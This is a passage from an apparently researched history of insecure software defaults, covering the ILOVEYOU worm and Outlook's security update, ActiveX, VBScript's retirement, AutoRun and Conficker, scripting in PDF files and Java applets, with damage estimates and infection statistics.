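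Of the 20 federal agencies the GAO contacted, seven escaped widespread infection, and Brock attributed this largely to their use of mail software other than Outlook. People at those agencies could still have run the script, but it could not easily have mailed itself to others. Training seems to have helped in a few places. The Departments of Justice and Commerce received many copies, but few employees opened them.

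At first Microsoft did not accept that its products were at fault. Scott Culp, who managed its Security Response Center, said there was no security vulnerability in Outlook and that the issue was "the social phenomenon of virus writing". Martin (2000), in *Social aspects of the Love Bug virus*, contrasted this with the view of Richard M. Smith, a security consultant, that very few people needed Windows Script Host, yet Microsoft had left it on by default. Culp was right in the narrow sense that the code worked as designed, but Microsoft had enabled a feature wanted by administrators for everyone, including people who had never heard of it. Martin also blamed the people who opened the attachment, among them a former congressman who did so despite having a warning from his own technicians in his inbox.

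### How many computers, and how much money

Samir Bhavnani of Computer Economics, a California research firm, told Voice of America that about 45 million people had received the e-mail. His figure still circulates, but as the number of infected computers. *Computer Virus Impact* (Ruston, 2000) quotes the rest of his calculation, in which about half of the recipients had suffered significant delay, at a median cost of $100 per user, and the total for the week would be about $10 billion.

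If half of 45 million people lost $100 each, the total would be $2.25 billion, not $10 billion. That is close to the firm's estimate for the first day alone, so the forecast may have assumed that the same people would lose another $100 on each of the following days. Martin was scathing about such estimates, but he also mistook the 45 million recipients for infected computers when he divided $10 billion by 45 million and got $222 per computer.

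Computer Economics then changed its total several times. BetaNews' *Love Bug Losses Estimated At $6.7 Bil, Still Mounting* (2000) reported that the total was $6.7 billion by 9 May and that Computer Economics multiplied the number of recipients by a median cost. The firm's own *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) put the total at $8.75 billion. SC Media's later *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage* put it at about $7.75 billion. According to Martin, the only other company giving estimates to the press was ICSA.net, a security firm. He noted that news of viruses was good for the security business.

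Multiplying an average by the number of recipients is a poor way to estimate the worm's damage, because the damage varied so much between organizations. The Veterans Health Administration received 7 million ILOVEYOU messages and spent about 240 hours recovering, by Brock's account. The Department of Labor needed more than 2,800 hours of work from employees and contractors. Some parts of the Department of Health and Human Services had disrupted e-mail for up to six days. NASA lost files that it had not backed up. Brock reported that early estimates of the worldwide damage ran from $100 million to over $10 billion, and said the GAO had no basis for choosing between them.

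CERT/CC came closest to counting the computers ILOVEYOU affected. By the afternoon of 8 May, more than 650 sites had reported over 500,000 affected systems. The true number was presumably higher, since many victims would not have reported anything. So the worm affected at least several hundred thousand computers within four days, and probably millions. Its cost is known only to within a factor of a hundred.

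### The Outlook E-mail Security Update

Microsoft soon changed its position. Tom Bailey, an Office product manager, said the company had to take decisive steps and said of the planned update, "we think this will eradicate this class of viruses". Microsoft released the Outlook E-mail Security Update for Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000 in June 2000, about five weeks after the outbreak.

The update stopped users from opening or saving more than thirty types of attachment, including programs, scripts, shortcuts and files that change the Windows registry. Earlier versions had warned people about risky attachments but let them continue, whereas users could not override the new block. Administrators of companies with Microsoft's mail server could adjust the list of blocked types, but home users could not. The list did not include Word and Excel documents, because people exchanged them constantly, or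 ZIP archives.

The update also added permission prompts to Outlook's programming interface. When another program tried to read the address book, Outlook showed a warning that this might be a virus. The user could refuse, allow it once or grant access for up to ten minutes. A separate prompt appeared when a program tried to send mail, and its Yes button stayed grey for a few seconds to keep users from clicking it by reflex. A third change applied stricter rules to messages formatted as web pages, so that scripts inside them no longer ran.

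These measures interfered with legitimate work. People who had sent each other small programs or Access databases by e-mail had to put them in a ZIP file first. Synchronising a handheld organiser or sending a form letter from Word to a list of contacts now set off the prompt. Software that sent mail overnight stopped and waited for somebody to click. Developers soon found ways round the prompt that an attacker could also have used. One add-on, Redemption, reached the same data through an older interface that the prompt did not cover, and a small utility, ClickYes, pressed the button for the user.

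The update was optional for most people, and many never installed it. In November 2000, CERT/CC was still receiving reports of a LoveLetter variant that promised secrets of the US president and the FBI, according to a summary on the news site LWN. In February 2001, a VBScript worm disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova spread through Outlook in the same way as ILOVEYOU. Outlook 2002, released later that year, included the attachment block and the prompts by default. As with Word 2000, this protected people who bought the new version. Outlook Express did not block attachments by default until 2002.

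Bailey's prediction came partly true. Script worms that used Outlook to mail themselves became rare. But SirCam, in the summer of 2001, collected addresses from files on the disk and sent its messages directly to mail servers, so no prompt appeared. MyDoom did the same in 2004 and sometimes arrived in a ZIP file, which Outlook allowed. The update's prompt protected only one way of sending mail, and attackers substituted their own. The update's attachment block held up better because an updated copy of Outlook refused to open the types of attachment SirCam used, so the worm had to rely on people with older or different software.

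Microsoft later relaxed the prompt but kept the attachment block. Starting with Outlook 2007, the prompt did not appear by default on computers with up-to-date antivirus software.

### ActiveX and what a signature proves

In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain showed how little a signature on an ActiveX control protects the user. He wrote a control named Exploder that shut down Windows 95 soon after someone visited his web page, and gave it a valid signature using an ordinary certificate he bought from VeriSign. VeriSign revoked the certificate because McLain had broken his promise not to sign harmful software, but this could not help anyone whose computer had already run the control.

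The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, gave a more alarming demonstration in early 1997. Its ActiveX control looked for Quicken, a personal finance program, and added a transfer to the list of payments waiting to go out. The next time the user paid their bills online, Quicken would send the extra payment with the user's authorisation. In Hardy's terms, Quicken was a confused deputy. The control did not need to break into a bank because it could edit a file that Quicken trusted, and a signature would not have prevented that edit.

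Microsoft answered that signatures made authors accountable, much as a brand name does for boxed software in a shop. Accountability is some deterrent to an established company, which has a reputation to lose, but a much weaker one to a criminal using a false name. Accountability also depends on victims working out which control harmed them, and a control with full access to the computer can delete the evidence. Identity checks sometimes failed too. In January 2001, VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of Microsoft Corporation to someone who had merely claimed to work there.

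Until 2004, the user's main protection was a dialog box asking whether to install the control. A web page could show the dialog again each time the user refused, and many sites that spread advertising software did so until the visitor gave in. Microsoft could also use a registry setting, called a kill bit, to block individual controls that turned out to be dangerous. Like the list of sensitive files that Hardy considered for Tymshare's compiler, this method needed a new entry for every new case.

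Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, changed the default so that Internet Explorer no longer opened the installation dialog by itself. The release came two and a half years after Bill Gates's Trustworthy Computing memo, in which he told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The browser now displayed a thin bar at the top of the page, and nothing happened unless the user clicked the bar and then agreed to the installation. Users could also permanently refuse everything from a particular publisher. Web pages opened from the computer's own disk had been subject to looser rules than pages on the internet, and the service pack made those rules stricter. It also began attaching the Mark of the Web to downloaded files, a label that Office's macro block would rely on 18 years later.

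Service Pack 2 was free, and Windows offered it through automatic updates to computers people already owned, so it reached ordinary users much sooner than a safer default in a new edition of Office could. Companies could delay it for about eight months while they tested their own software with it. As with the Message Bar in Office 2007, attackers could get around its protection by persuading users to click. Fraudulent video sites did this by telling visitors that they lacked a codec, the software needed to play a particular kind of video.

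That still left the controls already on the computer. Windows and other programs had installed many controls, most of them never meant for web pages, and any page could try to exploit a flaw in one. Internet Explorer 7, released in October 2006, disabled most of them until the user approved each one. Controls that the user had already run in the browser continued to work, much as previously enabled macros later did in Office.

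Some websites depended on ActiveX for much longer. South Korean banks and government offices had built their encryption and customer certificates on it, and still asked people to install controls in the 2010s. Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, the browser it introduced in 2015, but kept a mode that let companies open old pages with the Internet Explorer engine.

The change took even longer in Office. Documents could contain ActiveX controls from Office 97 onwards, usually buttons and boxes in forms. In September 2021, attackers used a malicious control in Word documents to exploit a flaw in the Internet Explorer engine, which Office still relied on. At the time, Office asked users before it enabled most controls. Office 2024, released in October 2024, disabled all of them by default without asking, and Microsoft extended this default to its subscription version of Office from April 2025.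 Users can turn the controls back on in the settings.

### The slow retirement of VBScript

Microsoft closed off the routes to these features one at a time, and left the broadest one until last.

| Route | Available from | Default change |
|---|---|---|
| Script attached to a message in Outlook | 1998 | 2001 |
| New ActiveX control offered by a web page | 1996 | 2004 |
| Installed ActiveX control used by a web page | 1996 | 2006 |
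| VBScript inside a web page | 1996 | 2019 |
| ActiveX control inside an Office document | 1997 | 2024 and 2025 |
| VBScript file double-clicked in Windows | 1998 | planned for about 2027 |

Double-clicking a VBScript file on an ordinary Windows computer in December 2026 will still run it. If the file has the Mark of the Web, Windows first shows a warning, which the user can dismiss with one click.

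Retirement began in the browser. Microsoft disabled VBScript in Internet Explorer in 2019, and since March 2023 Windows users have been able to uninstall it, according to BornCity's *VBScript deprecated; timeline of when it will disappear*. The formal announcement is from October 2023, the date given in Microsoft's *Deprecated features*. To deprecate a feature, in Microsoft's usage, is to stop developing it with a view to possible removal, so nothing stopped working that month. The detailed plan followed on 22 May 2024, as the index of Microsoft's *Windows IT Pro Blog* confirms. It has three phases:

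1. From version 24H2 of Windows 11, VBScript is an optional feature, but Windows installs it and turns it on by default.
2. Around 2027, Windows will no longer turn it on by default. Anyone who needs it can add it again in the settings.
3. At a date that Microsoft has not given, a future version of Windows will omit it entirely.

The second date has shifted slightly. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Prepare your VBA projects for VBScript deprecation in Windows* (2025) gave Office developers a date of "approximately 2026 or 2027". Ebi Study's *VBScript廃止はいつ？* (2026), a Japanese guide for administrators based on Microsoft's pages as of 17 October 2026, reports that the plan was again for about 2027 and that the first phase was still in force. If Microsoft keeps to this, the safer default will arrive roughly 27 years after ILOVEYOU, about the same as the gap between the Concept virus and the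 macro block.

Much of the delay comes from software that depends on VBScript without anybody noticing. In *VBScript deprecation*, a post for Microsoft, Sharma (2025) asked organisations to start looking for such software in preparation for the second phase. Ebi Study points out that searching for .vbs files is not enough, because installers and Excel macros can contain VBScript, and the person who wrote a logon script may have left the company years ago. Many Office macros used VBScript's functions for searching text by pattern, so Microsoft had to build those functions into Office in 2025 to keep the macros working.

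Microsoft is among the companies that still have to replace VBScript in their products. *State of vbscript deprecation June 2026* (Karl-WE, 2026), a post by an outside specialist on Microsoft's forum, lists parts of Windows and Office that still relied on VBScript, including the tools that activate both products and the command that sets up remote management. AMD's chipset driver installer also failed without it. Karl-WE supports the removal but doubts that everyone can be ready by the autumn of 2027. A replacement for the Windows activation script reached Windows 11 only with a preview update in August 2026, and Windows Server will not get one until its next major release, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft warns that killing VBScript could break Windows activation for businesses* (2026).

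The June 2000 update had avoided nearly all of this. It let Outlook block scripts that arrived by e-mail while companies' logon scripts continued to run. A month earlier, CERT/CC had advised that disabling Windows Script Host would stop the worm but might also disable functions that people wanted. In 2000, Microsoft would have found it hard to make that choice for all its customers. It is less clear why home computers, which have no logon scripts, needed Windows Script Host on by default for another quarter of a century. Part of the reason may be that Microsoft's own tools and other companies' installers used it there too.

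Security does not seem to have been the main reason for the retirement either. In its plan of May 2024, Microsoft emphasised that VBScript is old and that fewer people use it, and mentioned safety only in passing. It recommended JavaScript for web pages and PowerShell, a newer scripting system that it shipped with restrictive defaults, for automation. The plan does not mention removing Windows Script Host, which can also run files written in Microsoft's version of JavaScript. According to Expel's figures, criminals were already using such files to start ransomware attacks by 2022. Turning off VBScript will end the method that ILOVEYOU used, but a stranger's script in another language may still run when a user double-clicks it.

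## AutoRun and infected USB drives

Microsoft introduced AutoRun with Windows 95 so that people could install software from a CD without having to find the right file on it. When someone inserted a disc, Windows looked in its top folder for a text file named autorun.inf and followed the instructions in it. One line named a program to start, and others could set the disc's icon and label. A coding agent looks for its instruction file in much the same way. A related feature, AutoPlay, opens a menu of actions the user can choose for a disc or drive. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) explains that AutoPlay also reads autorun.inf and adds the commands it finds there to the menu.

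AutoRun suited CDs because nobody could change a disc after the factory had pressed it, so a virus on a customer's computer could not copy itself onto one. Customers still had to trust the publisher, and in 2005 the record company Sony BMG abused that trust. It sold music CDs that used AutoRun to install copy-protection software, which hid its own files from the user.

### What changed with USB drives

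Any computer can write to a USB drive, and people carry the drives from one computer to another. A worm could therefore spread as follows:

1. The worm waits on an infected computer until someone connects a USB drive. It copies itself to the drive and writes an autorun.inf file that names the copy.
2. The owner takes the drive to another computer and plugs it in.
3. Windows reads autorun.inf and either runs the worm or makes it easy for the user to do so.
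4. The worm infects every drive that anyone later connects to the second computer.

Windows also read autorun.inf on network drives (folders on another computer that appear as drives), so a worm could spread through a company without anyone carrying a USB drive between computers.

Schouwenberg (2009), who worked at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, wrote in Virus Bulletin that AutoRun had mainly been a way to spread Chinese malware aimed at online games. During 2008, writers of many other kinds of malware adopted it. People even found worms on new music players, digital picture frames and satnavs. This reminded Schouwenberg of the viruses that had spread on floppy disks some 15 years earlier, sometimes from the factory, but he thought AutoRun malware could infect a clean machine much more easily.

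How easily depended on the version of Windows:

| Version | What happened by default with an infected USB drive |
|---|---|
| Windows XP up to Service Pack 1 | The malware ran as soon as the user plugged in the drive |
| Windows XP with Service Pack 2 or 3 | The malware ran when the user opened the drive in Windows Explorer |
| Windows Vista | A menu appeared, with running the program as the default choice |
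| Windows 7 | A menu appeared without the program |

By 2009 these infections were no longer quite automatic on an up-to-date computer, though many press reports described them that way. XP needed a click, but it was one that nearly everybody makes after plugging in a drive. Vista's menu gave people a chance to refuse. Schouwenberg doubted that many would, and pointed out that the menu also had an option to do the same thing every time, which brought back the behaviour of the oldest version.

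### Conficker's menu entry

The Conficker worm took advantage of Vista's menu. Zdrnja (2009) examined the worm's autorun.inf file in *Conficker's autorun and social engineering*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer service that tracks attacks. The file contained about 60 kilobytes of random data, which kept some antivirus programs from properly scanning the drive. Windows ignored the random data and followed three lines hidden among it. One gave the location of the worm, in a folder named to look like the Windows recycle bin. Another set the icon to the standard picture of a folder, and the third set the menu text to "Open folder to view files".

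Vista's menu therefore had two entries that seemed to open the folder. The upper one, with the folder icon, ran Conficker, and the real command was below it. Vista did print "Install or run program" above the false entry, so a careful reader could have noticed the trick, but Windows let the worm's author write the text of the entry itself.

Conficker also spread over networks by guessing administrators' passwords and by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in October 2008. The patch did not stop the worm from arriving on a USB drive. By mid-January 2009 the worm had almost certainly infected millions of computers, according to Zdrnja, who advised administrators to disable AutoPlay unless they really needed it.

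### An off switch that did not work

On 20 January 2009, five days after Zdrnja's article, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, warned in *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* that Microsoft's instructions for turning AutoRun off were not fully effective. The warning covers two Windows registry settings. The first, Autorun, did not stop newly connected devices from running code. Microsoft said the second, NoDriveTypeAutorun, disabled AutoPlay on every type of drive, but even with it at its strictest, Windows could still run a program when the user clicked the drive's icon.

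US-CERT recommended a workaround by Nick Brown and Emin Atac, a registry entry that made Windows stop reading autorun.inf files. Microsoft already had a fix, but at first delivered it automatically only to Vista and Windows Server 2008. XP users had to find and install it themselves until 24 February 2009, when Microsoft began sending it to all affected systems. In a support article, Microsoft acknowledged that following its earlier guidance did not correctly disable AutoRun.

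The February fix left AutoRun on and only made sure that the setting to turn it off worked. Until then, administrators who had followed the old instructions wrongly believed they were protected.

### From Windows 7 to older computers

In the same month, Schouwenberg tested an early version of Windows 7 and found that it treated USB drives as Vista did. He asked Microsoft to stop offering programs from writable media, with a possible exception for signed ones. On 28 April, Microsoft announced almost exactly that change, without the exception. Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) attributes the change to a rise since the start of the year in malware that used AutoRun to spread through USB devices, with Conficker the best-known case. Windows 7, which went on sale that October, ignored the program named in a USB drive's autorun.inf file but still offered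 programs from CDs and DVDs. Its menu also now made clear when a program would run from external media.

Microsoft offered the same change to older versions of Windows on 25 August 2009, according to Hasse (2009), in *AutoPlay Windows 7 behavior backported*, and the revision history of the company's security advisory (Microsoft, 2009). Microsoft's index of posts dates Hasse's announcement to 11 September. Two later Microsoft accounts give November 2009, which is almost certainly a mistake.

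The August update was optional and available only from Microsoft's download site. Panda Security, an antivirus company, called it "effectively useless" for protecting XP users, who were still by far the largest group of Windows users.

On 8 February 2011, Microsoft began offering the update through Windows Update. Sean (2011), in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post for the security company F-Secure, noticed that XP listed the update as optional, although Microsoft had described it as important. Microsoft attributed this to a miscommunication, and on 22 February it changed the delivery so that computers with automatic updating would normally install the update without any action by the user. XP users who did nothing therefore got the safer setting about 18 months after the earlier optional update, and nearly two years after Microsoft had announced the change for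 Windows 7.

When The Register asked why Microsoft had waited so long to release the update, Jerry Bryant of Microsoft's security response team said that the industry had needed time to move to newer technology (*Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*, 2011). Makers of USB drives used AutoRun to start their installers, and after the update their customers had to open the drive and double-click the setup program. While Microsoft waited, some manufacturers added U3, which makes part of a USB drive appear to Windows as a CD, and others rewrote their instructions.

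### Why Microsoft called it a non-security update

Microsoft labelled the 2011 update "Important, non-security", even though it was meant to stop malware and was released alongside that month's security patches. Adam Shostack, a program manager at Microsoft who had been studying how Windows computers get compromised, explained the label on the day of the release. Microsoft used "security update" for fixes to vulnerabilities, which it defined as accidental flaws that let an attacker violate the security of the system. AutoRun did not fit this definition because it was a deliberate feature, which Microsoft had documented and still valued for its legitimate uses.

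Another reason he gave was that people expect a security update to fix a problem and all its known variants, and this update deliberately left AutoRun working on CDs. Microsoft also published a tool for customers who wanted the old behaviour back on USB drives.

The faulty off switch for AutoRun counts as a vulnerability on Shostack's definition, since Microsoft had meant it to work. An earlier Microsoft advisory had also treated it as one, with an entry in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. AutoRun itself did not count, even though it let a stranger's program run from a USB drive.

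Scott Culp had made a similar point about Outlook after ILOVEYOU, but he was defending a product Microsoft had not yet agreed to change. Shostack accepted that Microsoft should stop the misuse and disputed only what to call the remedy. His definition is consistent, but it classifies problems by the designer's intent and leaves out how much harm they do.

The *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert et al., 2011) estimated how malware had reached the computers cleaned by Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool in the first half of 2011. The tool ran on more than 600 million computers a month. The report attributed 43% of the infections it analysed to AutoRun (26% through USB and other removable drives, 17% through network drives) and about 6% to exploits of vulnerabilities.

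These shares are rough because nobody could examine each computer to see how the malware got in. Faulhaber and colleagues instead divided each family's infections equally among the methods it was known to use. Conficker used four methods, so 100 Conficker infections counted as 25 for each. The real split could have been very different. The tool also ran mostly on computers that received regular updates, where exploits of old flaws were less likely to work. Still, the gap between 43% and 6% is wide enough that AutoRun was probably the bigger problem on those computers.

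### How far infections fell

Microsoft published its results on 14 June 2011, four months after releasing the update. *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (Microsoft, 2011) reports that by May, infections per scanned computer had fallen 59% on XP and 74% on Vista from their 2010 rates. Holly Stewart of Microsoft's malware research centre said that XP and Vista had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before it (quoted in Softpedia, 2011).

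Other percentages differ mostly because they use a different starting point. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports that between January 2011, the last month before the update, and May 2011, infections fell by 62% on XP Service Pack 3, 68% on Vista Service Pack 1 and 82% on Vista Service Pack 2. The Register's monthly totals fell from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. Some of that drop may have come before February, so the comparison with January better indicates the update's effect.

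The figures cover every infection by the families of worms that used AutoRun, however the worm got in. Shostack had warned that good data on successful attacks through AutoRun itself would probably be impossible to collect. Help Net Security's *Huge decline of Autorun-abusing malware* quotes Stewart explaining that infections did not fall to zero because these worms had other ways to spread. If the update closed only one of several routes, and infections through the others did not fall, then infections through the closed route must have fallen by more than the published percentages.

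Computers that already had Microsoft's antivirus software also benefited. The number of attempted infections it blocked began to fall as soon as the update came out. Stewart had not expected this and compared it to a reduction in second-hand smoke. Bryant attributed the drop to fewer computers trying to infect others. In Microsoft's antivirus products for businesses, detections of malware that used autorun.inf fell by about 80% between February and May, according to Microsoft's *Windowsの自動実行機能 (Autorun) の無効化の効果について考える* (2011), a post for Japanese administrators.

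### Whether the update caused the fall

Before the update, the main evidence against AutoRun was a comparison between XP and Windows 7. *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (Stewart, 2011) looked at how often users of Microsoft's free antivirus program encountered the worms during 2010. In an average month, about 13% of XP users and 9% of Windows 7 users did. But XP computers were nearly 10 times as likely to be infected, and the difference in exposure explains only a small part of that.

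Stewart cautioned that causation was hard to prove. Windows 7 had other security improvements, and its users had newer computers and may have behaved differently. The exposure figures also covered only users of one antivirus program, while the infection figures came from the removal tool, so the two sets of figures described different groups of people.

The 2011 update made a better test possible, since it changed AutoRun on XP and Vista and left most other things as they were. Windows 7 did not need the update, so a similar fall there would have pointed to another cause, such as the worms' authors giving up. Faulhaber and colleagues made this comparison for Rimecud, a worm that relied heavily on AutoRun:

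| Version | Change in computers cleaned of Rimecud, per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | −2.7 |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | −1.3 |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | −2.2 |
| Windows 7 | −0.1 |

The contrast is less decisive than it appears, because Windows 7 had few infections to begin with. If it started with a tenth of XP's rate, as Stewart's figures for the whole group of worms suggest, the same percentage fall as XP's would have been only about 0.3 per 1,000. The actual fall was smaller, which favours the update as the cause, but the difference is slight.

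XP Service Pack 2 would be a closer comparison. It was nearly the same system as Service Pack 3 and had the same weakness, but Microsoft no longer supported it and did not send it the update. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* describes Microsoft's chart and says Service Pack 2 and Windows 7 both "saw little change". If so, infections fell by 62% on computers with the update and hardly at all on similar computers without it.

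That would be strong evidence, but the claim about Service Pack 2 depends on Threatpost's account, which mistakenly attributes Service Pack 3's 62% fall to Service Pack 1. Ryan Martin also describes the results in *Decline in PC Infections since Windows Update*. He confirms that Service Pack 2 did not get the update, but the only version for which he mentions little change is Windows 7. Little change on Service Pack 2 would also be puzzling, because if fewer infected drives were in circulation, it should have benefited a little even without the update. Perhaps its users mostly exchanged drives with one another, in offices or countries where few people updated Windows.

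Malware was not in general decline at the time. Faulhaber and colleagues found that overall infection rates on Windows 7 rose in the second quarter of 2011, mainly because of several other viruses and worms. Most of those also became more common on XP and Vista, but total infection rates there fell. Given this and the speed of the fall, the update seems the best explanation, although exactly how much of the fall it caused is unknown. The falling totals also mean that attackers had not replaced the lost infections by other methods, at least in the first few months.

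Some attackers may have switched from AutoRun to another Windows flaw. In 2010, Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, made famous a flaw that let a specially made shortcut on a USB drive run a program as soon as Windows displayed the shortcut's icon. Attempts to exploit this flaw increased significantly in the second quarter of 2011, just after the AutoRun update. Faulhaber and colleagues do not connect the increase to the update. Microsoft had also patched the shortcut flaw in August 2010, so the shortcut could not have worked on the same updated computers that AutoRun no longer infected.

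### What the update left open

CDs and DVDs kept their AutoRun entries. Shostack knew that someone could write malware that spread through discs, but he had seen none in circulation. He expected any such malware to spread slowly because people burned discs less often than they plugged in USB drives.

Devices that pose as CDs were a wider gap. Windows relies on a drive to report its own type, so it treated the CD part of a U3 drive as a real CD. Datamation's *Securing Windows autorun autoplay good method vs bad method* describes a 2008 LG mobile phone that also presented itself as a CD drive, so that customers could install its music software. Schouwenberg had seen no problem with U3 because a worm could not ordinarily write to the read-only part. That reasoning applies to a worm spreading between computers, but not to an attacker who prepares the device in advance.

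In Windows 7, an autorun.inf file on an ordinary USB drive could still set the drive's name and icon. Windows no longer offered to run the program named in autorun.inf, but a user could still start a worm by double-clicking the worm's file.

Worms of this kind continued to circulate. Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Has Twice the Infections of Windows 7* reports later Microsoft figures, apparently for the first half of 2012, in which the worms that Microsoft grouped as Win32/Autorun were still the most common malware, with a share of 11.3%. Microsoft counted blocked attempts as well as infections, so many of these detections may have been files that Windows would have ignored anyway.

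In late 2012, security companies warned of an outbreak of Vobfus, another AutoRun worm. Computerworld's *Security firms warn of spreading Windows AutoRun malware* reports that the worm downloaded programs that stole banking passwords, and that some variants turned off Windows Update so that victims would not receive patches against it. The companies advised disabling AutoRun on every version of Windows and limiting who could write to shared folders.

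## Scripting in PDF files, Java applets and AppleScript

Microsoft made every feature described so far, so the long delays might reflect the habits of one company. Adobe, Oracle and Apple also shipped software that ran strangers' instructions, so their histories help test that explanation. Each relied mainly on a different remedy. Adobe confined its PDF reader so that a hostile document could do less harm. Oracle made users click before a web page could start a Java program. Apple made macOS ask the user for permission the first time one application tried to control another.

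### JavaScript in PDF files

A PDF can contain programs written in JavaScript, the language of web pages. A tax form, for example, can use one to add up a column. Adobe Reader, the free program most people used to open PDFs, ran these scripts by default, some as soon as the document opened.

A script in a PDF could do much less than a Word macro, so attackers also needed a flaw in Reader. A typical attack went as follows:

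1. The victim opens a PDF from an e-mail or a web page, and Reader runs the script inside it.
2. The script fills much of Reader's memory with copies of the attacker's code.
3. The document triggers a flaw that sends Reader to the wrong place in memory for its next instruction.
4. That place probably holds one of the copies, and the code runs with the user's authority.

In 2008, criminals exploited flaws in two of Adobe Reader's own JavaScript functions. On 19 February 2009, Adobe warned that attackers were already using another flaw against selected targets. This flaw was in how Reader handled certain images, but the attacks still used JavaScript to fill memory. Qualys' *Should JavaScript be Disabled in Adobe Acrobat by Default?* (2009) reported that Adobe expected to have a patch by 11 March and that users could turn JavaScript off in the meantime.

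WeLiveSecurity's *PDF Pretty Darned Fatal* (2009), a post from the security company ESET, accused Adobe of an "arrogant refusal to learn from history". Word macro viruses had become rare, but Adobe still left JavaScript on by default, even though most PDFs had no use for it. The comparison gave Microsoft slightly too much credit, since its own macro problem would return in 2014. But Adobe never changed the default. Users who want JavaScript off must still untick a box, according to Adobe's help page *JavaScripts in PDFs as a security risk*.

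### The launch action

PDF files can also contain a launch action, an instruction to start another program. In *Escape From PDF*, posted on 29 March, Stevens (2010) demonstrated a PDF that used a launch action to run a program hidden in the same file, without exploiting any flaw. Reader asked the user for approval first, but Stevens could control part of the text in the warning, as Conficker's author had with Vista's menu. Foxit Reader, a rival program, ran the hidden program without asking. F-Secure wondered why the PDF format needed a way to start programs at all.

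Adobe changed its position in stages over the next three months. It first told the trade magazine eWeek that its existing protections were enough (Prince, *Researcher Exploits Adobe Reader Without Security Vulnerability*, 2010). By 7 April it was recommending that worried users change a setting themselves (Prince, *Adobe Recommends Mitigations for PDF Security Attack*, 2010). In mid-April, criminals began e-mailing PDFs that used the launch action to install Zeus, a Trojan that steals bank details, but Adobe still had not decided whether to make a permanent change (Prince, *Adobe Considers Next Step While Zeus Exploits PDF Security Issue*, 2010). On 29 June it released Reader 9.3.3, which turned the launch action off by default and corrected the warning, as Stevens (2010) confirmed in *Quickpost*.

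Adobe changed the default about eleven weeks after the first reported abuse, while Microsoft had taken years to change AutoRun. The decision was probably easier for Adobe than disabling JavaScript would have been, since few people would miss the launch action, but companies and governments had built forms that depended on JavaScript.

### Reader's sandbox

Adobe left JavaScript on and tried to limit what an attacker could do with it. In July 2010 it announced that the next version of Reader would run in a sandbox (Krebs on Security, 2010). It released that version, Reader X, in November. The sandbox, called Protected Mode, was on by default but covered only Windows.

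Protected Mode splits Reader into two parts. The first interprets the document and runs with very few rights. For anything more, such as access to a file, it must send a request to the second part, the broker, which allows or refuses it. Adobe's Kyle Randolph explained in eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Security Sandbox Expected to Come in Weeks* that Windows enforces the limits. Code that takes over the first part is therefore still confined. Threatpost's *Assessing the Adobe Reader X Sandbox* lists installing software and starting other programs among the actions the sandbox restricts. The broker's checks have to be correct, because the broker could itself become a confused deputy.

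When attackers exploited a new flaw in December 2011, Adobe rushed out a patch for Reader 9 but waited until January to patch Reader X, because the sandbox stopped the attack. The first known attack to escape the sandbox came in February 2013, more than two years after its release. Adobe had warned in *Adobe Reader X Now Available* (2010) that sandboxing was not a "silver bullet".

The first version of Protected Mode concentrated on preventing attackers from installing malware. Preventing them from stealing information is harder, because Reader has to read files to work. Adobe extended Protected Mode to block data theft in Reader XI, released in 2012, but the protection was incomplete. In *EXPMON detected sophisticated zero-day fingerprinting attack targeting Adobe Reader users*, Li (2026) analysed a PDF whose script could read any file the sandboxed program could access and send information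 to the attacker. The script used a flaw to call functions Adobe reserves for trusted documents.

Attackers had been using that flaw since at least November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months*. Adobe (2026) released a patch on 11 April, four days after Li's post. Until then, The Stack's *Adobe Reader 0day abused in wild to deliver three-stage exploit chain* suggested turning off JavaScript, the same advice users had received in February 2009.

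### Java applets

An applet is a small Java program embedded in a web page. Sun Microsystems introduced applets in 1995, and Oracle took over Java when it bought Sun in 2010. A browser with the Java plug-in, an add-on that let it run Java programs, started an applet as soon as the page loaded. Some companies used applets for internal software, and banks used them for customer logins.

Unlike ActiveX controls, unsigned applets ran in a sandbox from the beginning. An applet could draw on the page and exchange data with the site it came from, but Java's security manager stopped it from reading the user's files or starting programs. Java enforced these limits itself, in the same process as the applet, which was a weakness that Adobe's design avoided. A mistake in one of Java's many components could let an applet switch off the security manager and then do anything the user could do.

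Two attacks in 2012 exposed this weakness. In the spring, the Flashback malware infected more than half a million Macs through a Java flaw. Oracle had fixed the flaw in February, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and released the fix seven weeks later. In August, attackers exploited an unpatched flaw in Java 7, and Oracle released an emergency fix at the end of the month.

The same thing happened again in January 2013. CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, an alert first issued on 10 January, warned that attackers were exploiting a new flaw and that exploit code was public. Criminals could also get the code in ready-made attack kits, according to Dark Reading's *Oracle Fixes Zero Day Java Flaws Patch Now*.

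Apple acted first. On 11 January, it used its built-in malware protection, which could set a minimum version for a plug-in, to require a version of Java 7 higher than any Oracle had released. This disabled the plug-in on Macs until a fix was available (MacRumors, *Oracle Updates Java 7 to Address Security Vulnerability*, 2013). On the same day, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, made its users click before Java would run.

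Oracle released its patch on 13 January and raised Java's default security level from Medium to High. At Medium, unsigned applets ran without a prompt as long as Java was up to date, so a new flaw left even fully updated computers exposed. At High, Java always showed a prompt before running an unsigned applet. Oracle's stated aim was "to prevent silent exploitation", and the change should have done that for people who didn't know a page contained an applet. It came more than 17 years after Sun introduced applets but less than a year after Flashback.

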